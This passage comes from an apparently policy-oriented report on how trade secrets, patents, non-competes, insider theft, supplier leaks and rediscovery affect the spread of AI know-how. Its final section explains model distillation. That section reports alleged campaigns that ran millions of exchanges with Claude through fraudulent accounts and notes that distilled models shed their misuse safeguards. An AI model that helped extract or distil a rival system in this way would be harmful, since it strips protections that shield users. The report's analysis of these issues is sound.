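The rise in chemical patenting alone would prove little, because patenting might have been rising everywhere, for instance because patent lawyers had become cheaper. So Moser subtracted the change in machinery patenting from the change in chemical patenting over the same years. Donges and Selgert used the same method, called difference-in-differences, for the districts Prussia annexed. Better chemical analysis would have affected only chemicals, because machines had always been easy to copy. Chemical patenting rose by about 15 percentage points after 1876, while machinery patenting barely changed. If the two industries would otherwise have changed in parallel,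 as the method assumes, almost the whole rise must come from something particular to chemicals.

It can't identify what caused the shift toward patenting. Better chemical analysis is a good candidate, but the mix of exhibitors was changing too. Companies made up 15% of the American chemical exhibitors in 1851, 44% in 1876 and 85% in 1915, and a company may be more likely to patent than a lone inventor, however advanced chemistry is. The numbers are also small. The 2007 version of the data has 63 American chemical exhibits for 1893, about ten of them patented. Still, the timing fits the explanation that better analysis encouraged patenting, and chemicals later became one of the industries that rely most on patents, which fits it too.

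### Whether more patenting spread invention

The rise in chemical patenting also let Moser study how knowledge spreads. If inventors with patents are more willing to explain their work, people in more places should be able to build on it. There are old examples of both openness after patenting and strict secrecy. The English iron founder Robert Ransome began advertising a new ploughshare across East Anglia only after patenting it in 1803. In seventeenth-century Bologna, silk weavers hanged Ugolino Menzani for telling Venetians about a new silk-twisting machine.

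Moser (2011), in *Do Patents Weaken the Localization of Innovations?*, measured how concentrated American invention was at the same world's fairs, using an index that adds up the squares of each place's share of the exhibits. The index equals 1 if one place made everything and 0.1 if ten places made a tenth each. After 1876 it fell by more than 70% for chemicals and by roughly 25% for manufacturing machinery. A 1% increase in the share of patented innovations was associated with a 1.3% decrease in concentration. Chemical factories hardly changed location in this period, so the spread of invention did not simply follow the spread of production.

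This is the most direct historical evidence that patents help spread knowledge, but subtracting the machinery trend does not rule out other explanations. The same advances that pushed chemists towards patents also let them analyse each other's products and gave people everywhere better tools for inventing new ones. Chemical invention would probably have spread out to some extent even without patents. Moser's result is therefore about as good evidence that reverse engineering spreads knowledge as that patents do.

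### Ordering inventors to keep quiet

Cases where a government changed the rules while the science stayed the same help to separate the two. In July 1940 Congress authorised the US patent office to order applicants to keep their inventions secret. While an order was in force, the applicant could not get a patent and could go to prison for disclosing the invention. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the Second World War, roughly one for every 25 applications, on subjects that included radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. On 30 November 1945 it cancelled nearly all the orders that remained.

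Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used that mass cancellation to measure how secrecy affected later invention. An invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with ordinary patents of the same year and technical class, checking whether any later patent, up to 1979, cited them as earlier work. Gross then looked at whether the gap between the two groups changed from the early to the late years of the war, because the gap alone would mislead, as officials had picked out the important inventions for secrecy.

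Among firms that did no research for the war effort, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials considered for secrecy but did not make secret showed no such pattern, which suggests that the secrecy orders caused the difference. The gap came from citations by inventions filed three or four years after the secret ones. Inventions filed later cited both groups about equally, so long periods of secrecy prevented some follow-on work but did not permanently suppress the ideas.

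Gross found no effect for firms with war research contracts, possibly because these firms could ask permission to share a secret invention with reliable partners, especially military suppliers.

There are two reasons for caution. American patents did not list citations until February 1947, so any earlier follow-on work is missing from the count. Gross got similar results by tracing new technical words through patent titles, which avoids this problem but relied on a small number of words. The orders also probably did more harm than ordinary secrecy does, because they generally kept inventions off the market, whereas a company can sell products made with a trade secret. Chemicals that first appeared in Du Pont's secret patents, for example, were almost entirely missing from the company's 1944 and 1946 catalogues.

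The orders do seem to have kept information from the public. Gross found that words from secret patents, such as "radar", "fission" and "penicillin", became much more common in print after 1945, compared with new words from ordinary patents. But the policy was meant to keep technology from foreign competitors, and word counts don't measure what foreign spies learned.

### Publishing applications earlier

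The United States made the opposite change in 1999. Before the change, the patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required publication after 18 months, for applications filed from 29 November 2000. The exclusive right an inventor could get stayed much the same, so the change comes close to a test of disclosure alone.

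In *Patent Publication and Innovation* (2022), Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu studied 316,563 American applications whose inventors had also applied for a European patent on the same invention. Since the 1970s, Europe had published applications after 18 months, so each European application matched its American counterpart in quality and subject but was unaffected by the change in the law.

After the change, American patents received 14.7% more citations from later patents over ten years than the comparison with their twins would predict. The wait for the first few citations fell by 25% to 29%. Applications for very similar inventions became less alike, which suggests that inventors saw what others were doing and avoided repeating it. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* also found less duplicated research after the Act. Baruffaldi and Simeth's *Patents and knowledge diffusion*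 compared applications filed just before and just after the new rule began, and found that the later ones received more citations.

Some of the faster citation may be mechanical, since an application is easier to cite once it is public. The Act also let applicants who gave up foreign protection keep their applications secret until grant. The European twin was already public after 18 months, so a determined American could have read the invention there, which probably makes the estimate too low. The effect was larger for inventions with a Japanese twin, presumably because fewer Americans could read it.

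Hegde and colleagues found no sign that early publication harmed inventors or reduced the flow of new inventions, as twenty-six Nobel laureates had predicted in a letter to the Senate opposing it. Firms in fields where patents had been slow to issue, which now had to disclose much sooner, increased their research spending. A firm whose disclosure sped up by 16 months more than another's spent about 4% more on research. But these firms still expected a patent. A company that had to publish a trade secret would get nothing in return, so it might react quite differently.

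### Letting others use what is already public

Compulsory licensing offers a test of how a patent owner's exclusive rights affect the spread of knowledge, because the patent is already public and the government lets other firms use the invention without the owner's consent. The United States did this with German-owned patents after the First World War. It confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and American firms took licences on 727 of them between 1919 and 1926.

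Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, divided the relevant parts of chemistry into 7,248 narrow technologies. In 336 of these, an American firm had licensed at least one German patent. They compared the change in American patenting in these 336 technologies with that in the rest, which removes much of the influence of new tariffs and better chemistry teaching. American inventors produced 20% to 25% more patents in the licensed technologies.

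Firms took out most of the licences by 1922, but the full gain came eight or nine years after licensing and was strongest for patents granted after 1931. American chemists had the published patents and the legal right to use them, but still could not make many of the products. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company had Bayer's patents and machinery, but could not work out how to make 63 of the drugs because the American authorities had jailed or deported the Germans who ran the plant. Some of the patents were also deliberately incomplete. BASF's patent on making ammonia from nitrogen gave exact temperatures and pressures but left out the details of the catalyst, and American firms needed nearly a decade to reproduce the process.

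The study's weak point is that American firms chose what to license. They may have picked technologies that were about to grow anyway, which would make the estimate too high, or ones where they were furthest behind, which would make it too low. Moser and Voena checked this by using all the patents available to license instead of only those firms chose, and the result held. French inventors, who could not take out these licences, showed no similar gain. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, but the result is fairly strong evidence that being allowed to use a leader's technology helps a follower after several years of practice.

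Moser, in *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, reports that German inventors also patented more where compulsory licensing applied, by 28% overall and by 17% when only valuable patents are counted. Part of the larger increase may be defensive, since a firm facing new competitors has reason to surround its products with minor patents. The Germans had lost protection in the United States but not at home, so their response doesn't show how a leading company would behave after losing protection everywhere.

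In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most American telephone service, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge within the United States. According to VoxEU's *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, the settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) matched Bell's patents with similar patents from other owners and compared how much later work built on each. Follow-on innovation rose and stayed higher, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version of the study put the rise at 17% over the first five years and traced it mainly to young and small companies.

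The difference probably arose because Bell kept its telephone monopoly and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary. A start-up could now legally build a better telephone exchange, but had hardly anyone to sell it to. Free access to an invention helps followers only if they can also reach customers. The settlement also barred Bell from entering other industries, so newcomers there both gained free patents and lost a potential competitor. The study cannot easily separate these two effects.

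### Rivals who shared freely

Competitors sometimes share what they know instead of patenting it or keeping it secret. Between 1850 and 1875, iron producers in the Cleveland district of north-east England told each other how they had built their blast furnaces and how well these performed. The furnaces improved rapidly. The economic historian Robert Allen called this sharing collective invention. Alessandro Nuvolari found the same practice among the engineers who improved steam engines in Cornwall, and patents were rare in both places.

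Collective invention is the fastest way for knowledge to spread, since nobody has to wait for a patent to expire or a secret to come out. But the improvements were mostly small and added up over time, and Moser notes that the benefits seem to have stayed extremely local. A furnace owner in another country would have gained much less than a neighbour. No law produced the sharing, so weakening legal protection would not necessarily bring it about. A company that loses its legal protection might share more, because it has less to lose by sharing, or it might guard its know-how more closely.

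### Which parts of AI know-how rivals can reverse engineer

How fast knowledge spreads seems to depend more on how easily rivals can reverse engineer a product than on whether the country has patents. American and British inventors patented the same kinds of things under very different laws, while a change in chemical analysis altered what chemists patented even though the law stayed the same. Most AI know-how is hard to reverse engineer, although the difficulty varies a good deal from part to part.

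Algorithmic secrets resemble Hancock's rubber machine because customers see what the model produces but not how the developer trained it. A model's speed, price and behaviour may give some hints, but a good training method could stay hidden as long as the people who know it stay quiet, though other laboratories may discover it independently. Developers rarely patent such methods, so abolishing patents would release few of them. A duty to publish methods would release many more, judging by what happened when the United States began publishing patent applications sooner.

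Model weights are hard to work out from a model's answers but easy to copy once someone has the file. The nearest historical case is the first Golden Delicious apple tree. In the early twentieth century, American law did not allow patents on plants, and anyone with a cutting from the tree could grow the same apples without knowing anything about breeding, so the nursery that owned it put it in a cage with a burglar alarm. Weights likewise need protection against theft more than against study of the model's answers.

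Rivals can easily learn what a model can do, since any customer can find out. They can also train their own model on its answers, a form of reverse engineering that may carry over some abilities without revealing the original method. The public text in the training data is easy to collect again, but rivals can learn about the refined material only to the extent that the model's answers reflect it.

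A rival can take apart any chip it can buy, so hardware designs are easier to study than training methods. Chip-manufacturing skill and the tacit knowledge of researchers who train models are much harder to get. Winthrop had the patents and the machines but still could not make the drugs. A company that stole a rival's training code might have similar trouble if it had nobody who had used the code. The trouble would probably last less than the eight or nine years American chemistry needed, because the company's own researchers would already know how to train large models.

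The ease of reverse-engineering AI secrets could change, as it did for chemicals. If AI systems become good at inferring from a model's behaviour how its developer trained it, algorithmic secrets will become easy to reverse-engineer. Trade secret law would then protect them less, since it permits reverse engineering, and developers would have the same reason to want patents that chemists had after 1869. The availability of patents on training methods would make much difference to the spread of AI only if this happened.

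## How AI know-how leaves a company, and which routes the law can close

Studying a finished model reveals little about how its developer trained it, so a rival has to learn the method from someone who knows it, copy a file, or work the method out independently. Other industries have long had the same problem. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. The information spread through employees who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, suppliers, customers, patents and reverse engineering. This delay of about a year occurred with trade secret law already in place.

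A company can also know how something works without being able to make it. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) found that imitators of 48 new products needed about 70% of the time the original developers took.

### Published papers and open weights

Some know-how leaves because its owner gives it away. In June 2017 Google researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which described the transformer, the design that most of today's frontier models build on. OpenAI released its first GPT model, a transformer, a year later. Google obtained a patent on the design in 2019 but has not used it to stop competitors.

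Releasing an open-weight model transfers more than publishing a paper does, because anyone who downloads the model has a working system the same day. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, with a paper explaining the training method and a licence that allowed almost any use.

Trade secret law does not cover this route, since publication ends the secret. The developer keeps only the licence conditions and copyright, to the extent that copyright covers weights at all. These can do little to stop the weights from spreading. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers for non-commercial use, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already downloaded the file and kept sharing it.

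So weaker law would not speed up the spread of anything a company has already published. It could change what companies choose to publish.

### Employees who change jobs

A researcher who moves to a competitor can bring an unpublished training method and the tacit knowledge needed to make it work, in as little as a few weeks. In many American states, an employer can delay this with a non-compete agreement, in which the employee promises not to work for a competitor for some period after leaving.

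California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. A statute in force since 2024 makes them unenforceable there even if the employee signed in another state. Some states also let a judge block a new job on the theory that the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets, but a California appeals court rejected that theory in 2002. An engineer can therefore leave OpenAI on a Friday and start at Anthropic, in the same city, on Monday, but still may not disclose OpenAI's secrets. Google DeepMind employs many of its researchers in London, where courts enforce non-competes that they consider reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company was paying some of these researchers to stay out of the industry for up to a year.

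The best evidence on what non-competes do comes from Michigan, which repealed its old ban on them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it replaced its antitrust statutes. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patent records to compare how often inventors changed employers in Michigan and in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. After the repeal, Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to switch employers. The effect was about twice as large for inventors who specialised in a narrow field.

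Researchers at frontier AI companies are mostly specialists, so the larger figure is probably the better guide. Even a reduction that large would leave about five moves in six. A one-year non-compete would also delay many of the moves it didn't prevent, which might matter more when a training method can be out of date in a year. But Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that enforcing non-competes in Michigan drove inventors to states that didn't enforce them, and that the most productive inventors were more likely to leave. An AI company that imposed non-competes outside California might lose researchers to companies there in the same way.

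For most American AI developers, then, non-compete law is already about as weak as it can get. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationally in 2024, but a Texas court set the rule aside. The ban would have changed very little in San Francisco. The law also only partly explains why AI researchers change jobs so easily. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found unusually high mobility among computer workers across California, but not among Californians in other industries, even though the same law covered them.

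That leaves trade secret law to restrain departing employees. According to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*, lawyers say AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees because they compete hard for engineers and have few other kinds of intellectual property to rely on.

xAI's September 2025 suit against OpenAI is the most informative of these because it concerned frontier models. xAI first alleged that employees had taken source code and other confidential information to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that version in February 2026. xAI then narrowed the case to one senior engineer, Xuechen Li, who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. It argued that OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, which Li understood, and that OpenAI wanted to know how xAI had built Grok 4.

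Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), Lin found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Lin did not want to make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work", which they routinely do. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. xAI's separate suit against Li, who denied wrongdoing, was still open at that point.

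This ruling concerned only one complaint, and a plaintiff with stronger evidence might do better. But such evidence will usually be hard to find. If a researcher explains a training method in one sentence at a job interview, there may be no record of it, and the listener may not know the method was secret.

Companies win these cases more often when someone has copied files. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project shortly before he left, and Uber soon bought his new company. Google's project had become a separate company, Waymo, by the time it sued Uber in February 2017. A year later Uber settled for shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information. Levandowski pleaded guilty to trade secret theft and was sentenced to 18 months, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

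The largest current dispute of this kind concerns consumer devices, not AI models. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees in July 2026, and in August it said that at least 11 more had kept or used its information (Law360, *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*). OpenAI denied the claims and countersued on 27 November, accusing Apple of getting OpenAI's hardware plans by rehiring someone who had spent six months at OpenAI. OpenAI says that 400 people have moved to it from Apple (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets*, 2026) and that Apple's suit is meant to scare others out of following them. Neither side has proved its case. *Safeguarding innovation and trade secrets in American AI leadership* (Villasenor, 2025) warned Congress more generally that companies can impede competition by claiming too much as a trade secret.

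If fear of a lawsuit can keep people from changing jobs, trade secret law may slow the spread of know-how even when the employer would lose in court. Weaker law would reduce that fear and make it less risky to leave with company documents. It would have much less effect on the spread of what people carry in their heads, because the law seldom stops that now.

### Theft by insiders

Linwei Ding's case is the fullest test so far of criminal law against theft from an AI company. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. About three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files. He took thousands of pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They covered chip designs and the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models.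 In 2023 he founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to train large models. Prosecutors said the company proposed in its documents to copy Google's computing platform and adapt it to China's needs (Business Today, 2026).

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, the more serious crime of stealing to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage verdicts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the theft verdicts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence connected Ding to Chinese companies, which The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes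 from the Chinese state. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). MLex reports that he is appealing.

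Congress could have cut the ten-year maximum for theft to one year without changing this sentence, so modestly weaker penalties might matter little in practice. They might still matter to someone planning a more organised theft, whom a judge would presumably punish more harshly. More than four years passed between the first copying and the sentence, and in that time several generations of models were released and superseded. A conviction that late cannot restore a company's lead, though prosecution can deter other thieves and an early arrest can stop a thief from using the material.

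Nobody knows how many insiders the law deters from taking AI know-how. Court records cover only people who tried and were caught, not those who were too afraid to try or those who did so undetected.

The evidence is better on how much stolen information helps the country that receives it. East Germany's foreign intelligence service ran informants in West German companies and research institutes, and its index of their reports survived the end of the Cold War. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, sorted the reports from 1970 to 1989 by industry and found that East German productivity caught up with West Germany's faster in the industries that received more of them. They estimate that without the spying, the productivity gap between the two countries would have been about 13% larger at the end of the period.

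That is a real gain, but most of the gap remained after twenty years of spying by a very capable service. Most of the benefit came from a relatively small number of high-quality reports, and it was greatest in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. An earlier version of the study also found signs that spying had replaced some of the country's own research. The estimate is imperfect because the intelligence service may have targeted industries the government already favoured in other ways, and Glitz and Meyersson could only partly adjust for that.

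China's AI developers are much closer to the frontier than East Germany's computer makers were. If the pattern holds, a few well-chosen algorithmic secrets would be worth more to them than to a distant follower. The pattern also means that the number of leaks is a poor measure of the damage, because one good document can help a recipient more than thousands of pages about chips it has no factory to make.

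West German law forbade all of this, and the informants risked prison. Many worked for a foreign state that paid, trained and sometimes rescued them. Trade secret law probably deters an engineer planning a start-up much more than it deters a state-backed informant.

### Intrusion from outside

In early 2023, an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the company's latest technology. The New York Times revealed the incident in July 2024 and reported that the intruder took details from these discussions but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board. They believed the intruder was a private individual with no connection to a foreign government, and they did not inform the FBI or the public.

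The law therefore had no chance to act in this case. A victim may have good reasons to keep quiet, since a prosecution brings publicity and may require the company to explain in court which secrets it lost. But laws against hacking and trade secret theft can hardly deter intruders if companies do not report break-ins.

When the intruder, or the company that ends up with the material, is abroad, a report may not help either. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short against people beyond the reach of American courts. The United States has begun to use sanctions instead, and in February 2026 it imposed the first ones under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. In October it sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities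 over trade secret theft*). Sanctions can cut a company off from American banks and suppliers without a court case. They hurt less if the company does little business with Americans, and a small firm set up to use stolen files may do none.

Within hours, an intruder can take anything the company keeps on a connected computer, including the weights. The law rarely reaches intruders, so weakening it would hardly increase this risk.

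### Suppliers who serve several developers

A developer can guard its own network well and still lose know-how through a supplier it shares with rivals. After the breach of Mercor, which supplies training data, Toner told the Senate in April that much of the stolen data could probably help train advanced models. Because Mercor serves several competing developers, one theft could expose data that each had commissioned.

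The legal consequences so far seem to have fallen more on Mercor than on the hackers. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人Pro, 2026), a Chinese survey of the data industry, mentions class actions against Mercor and reports that Meta suspended work with the company. Yet by July Mercor was negotiating with investors at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its previous one, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026).

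A supplier can also spread know-how by selling to the next customer. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is looking for clients there, including Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Other suppliers already sell to Chinese developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms.

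Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor, says it has turned down such business. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, on Scale's blog, Fenkell (2026) argues that training data carries the expertise of the people who wrote it and reveals what the developers who ordered it are trying to build. The argument is plausible, although Scale would benefit if Mercor's customers believed it. Mercor's chief executive denies that the company is helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*).

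The law treats a supplier much as it treats a departing employee. If Mercor sold one client's confidential dataset to another, that would normally be a breach of contract and could be misappropriation. If it used what it had learned from years of work for OpenAI to design a better dataset for another client, that would look more like using general skill. It would be hard to say which applied if a supplier wrote a programming exercise for one developer and drew on it the next day to write a slightly different one for another.

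Weaker trade secret law would probably matter more for leaks through suppliers than for intrusions. Suppliers like Mercor are American companies with assets, which makes them easy to sue, and they have a reputation to protect. If developers could no longer rely on the courts to stop suppliers from passing on their secrets, some would pay for exclusivity or make the data themselves. Smaller developers that could afford neither would lose the most.

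### Independent rediscovery

Independent discovery, which trade secret law permits and only a patent could stop, may be one of the most common routes. Cotropia and Lemley (2009), in *Copying in Patent Law*, read the complaints in a large sample of American patent lawsuits and found that only about one in ten alleged that the defendant had copied the invention. Patent owners don't have to prove copying, so some may have left it out, but those with evidence had good reason to mention it. In most of the remaining cases, the defendant probably developed the invention independently.

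Frontier AI companies have similar computers, hire from the same graduate programmes and read the same papers, so they seem even more likely to arrive at the same ideas. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and hid both its training method and most of its reasoning. Four months later DeepSeek published a method that produced comparable results. OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had also trained on answers from OpenAI's models, but no one has shown that it copied the method itself. Seeing that o1 worked must have helped DeepSeek. Toner warned the Senate against assuming that Chinese advances rest only on theft, because Chinese AI scientists "are genuinely innovative".

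A recent appeal ruling makes it somewhat safer for companies to rediscover a rival's secrets. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, threw out a $40 million verdict that Comet Technologies had won against XP Power and ordered a new trial. It held that the trial judge was wrong to tell the jury that XP had to prove Comet's secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*. The ruling shifts the risk of missing evidence towards the company that sues, which could matter a good deal when two laboratories use the same trick and neither can show exactly where the other got it.

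The law can delay rivals only until they would have found a method themselves. The other routes therefore matter most for secrets that are hard to rediscover, such as a surprising result from a very expensive experiment that no rival would have thought to run.

### What companies would do if the law were weaker

A company that could no longer rely on the courts to protect its know-how would have a reason to restrict access to it more tightly. Suppose 300 people at a company know a training method, and 2% of them pass it to a competitor in a given year, making six leaks. If weaker law raised the rate to 3%, there would be nine, but the company could get back to six by telling only 200 people. Its own research would suffer, because the other 100 could no longer build on the method or spot a mistake in it. Those 100 would also take less know-how with them when they changed jobs, so it might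 spread more slowly than before the law changed.

OpenAI's behavior somewhat fits the idea that companies turn to practical secrecy where the law gives them little protection. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted access to its most sensitive algorithms and projects. While it was developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. OpenAI tightened its security further after DeepSeek released R1. It was worried about foreign spies and about rivals training on its models' answers, and the law offers little help against either.

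AI developers also publish less about their models than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, design and mixture of training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay strategically important papers on generative AI by six months and had made approval to publish harder to get. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave developers an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used different questions and covered a somewhat different set of companies, which may account for some of the fall.

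But American trade secret law did not weaken in these years, and Congress had strengthened it in 2016. The companies became more secretive anyway, apparently because their secrets had become so valuable and the competition so close, so strong legal protection evidently does not persuade a developer to publish.

DeepSeek published its methods and weights even though Chinese courts are not known for protecting trade secrets especially well, which is evidence against the view that weak protection leads to secrecy. A company that is behind gains more from openness, because openness attracts researchers and users and the company has less of a lead to lose. How much a developer publishes thus seems to depend more on whether it is ahead or behind than on the law.

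Png's studies of American state laws come closest to directly measuring how companies respond to trade secret protection. States began adopting the Uniform Trade Secrets Act at different times from around 1980, and it strengthened or clarified the law more in some states than in others. In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) found that stronger protection was associated with higher research spending, mainly at larger companies and in high-technology industries. In *Secrecy and Patents*, published the same year, Png found that companies took out almost 39% fewer patents one year after their state adopted the Act, though the effect was smaller in later years. Companies had apparently kept more inventions secret because the law protected secrets better.

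If this effect also works in reverse, weaker trade secret law would push inventions into patents, where everyone can read them, which is the opposite of what the locked-doors argument predicts. Both could happen, to different kinds of know-how. A manufacturer in 1985 that trusted the courts less to protect its secrets could patent its new machine instead. An AI developer with an unpatentable dataset, or a training trick whose use by others it could never detect, does not have that choice and would be more likely to restrict access. Png's figures cover all of American manufacturing, so they cannot show how a handful of AI companies would divide their secrets between patenting and restricting access.

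Apart from any effect on leaks, weaker law might lead frontier developers to spend less on research, as Png's first result implies, and that would leave fewer new methods for anyone to take. Png found this effect among large, high-technology companies, which frontier developers are. But they are spending enormous sums even though the law already fails to stop their researchers from leaving, so it is hard to believe that trade secret law is a large part of what keeps them investing.

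## Distillation: learning from a rival's model through its answers

In distillation, a rival uses a developer's model as a customer would, keeps the answers, and trains its own model on them, without hiring the developer's staff or copying its files. The law protects developers less against distillation than against almost any other way of taking AI know-how, and three bills before Congress would change that.

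### How distillation works

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean of Google introduced the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) as a way to make a small model (the student) nearly as good as a large one (the teacher). Shown a picture of a cat, a teacher might put the probability of "cat" at 90%, of "lynx" at 9% and of "lorry" at almost nothing. The student can learn more from these probabilities than from the label "cat" alone, because they also indicate that cats look like lynxes. Training adjusts the student to reduce −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for answer i and qᵢ is the student's. This quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

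Distillation today is simpler because customers of a commercial language model usually get text rather than a full set of probabilities. The student's developer writes many questions and tasks, sends them to the teacher and collects the answers. It can discard bad answers by running the code or checking the mathematics in them. Then it trains the student to predict the remaining answers, one word fragment at a time. With enough examples, the student starts to handle new questions as the teacher would.

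A teacher can also write practice tasks and grade the student's work against a rubric. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using its model Claude for both, including to produce tens of thousands of tasks. When the teacher grades the student's attempts, training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The student never imitates the teacher's answers, so it could in principle become better than the teacher at the task.

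Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions. Academics distil commercial models for research, which Toner says is largely accepted as long as they aren't building a competitor.

Distillation gives the student's developer examples of good work, such as a proof written out step by step, or a programming session in which the model splits up a job, runs a tool, notices an error and fixes it. Developers pay human experts a great deal for such examples, so distillation mainly saves the student's developer the cost and delay of making refined training data. Toner describes it as accelerating or skipping certain phases of development. Distillation can't reproduce a whole model. The student's developer doesn't get the teacher's weights, the software and data centres that trained it, or the recipe, meaning the order of training steps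 and the choices behind them. It also needs its own base model, chips and engineers before it can start.

Safeguards transfer less reliably than skills. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its protections against misuse. This makes sense because thousands of examples of good code don't teach a student model when to refuse. The student's developer can choose to add its own safeguards.

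### What experiments show about the gain

Gudibande and colleagues tested an early form of distillation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters judged about 70% of these models' outputs to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered heavily.

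Reasoning transferred much better. In its January 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek tried two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model made by Alibaba. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practised on problems and got rewards for correct answers, brought it to 47% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American high-school students. Training the same model instead on about 800,000 examples made with R1 brought it to 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself.

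That is a large gain, and the comparison is fair because both versions began from the same model. But the result does not carry over directly to a company trying to build a frontier model. The student was about a twentieth of the teacher's size and performed worse than the teacher. A company whose model is already close to the best cannot learn from a much stronger teacher, because none exists. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Distillation should therefore help a follower most when it is well behind, and in the skills where it is behind.

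### The alleged campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. On 10 June it wrote to two senators about a bigger campaign, which it attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba. According to a report on Euronext, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day.

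| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Abilities it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | multi-step reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by AI agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | multi-step reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

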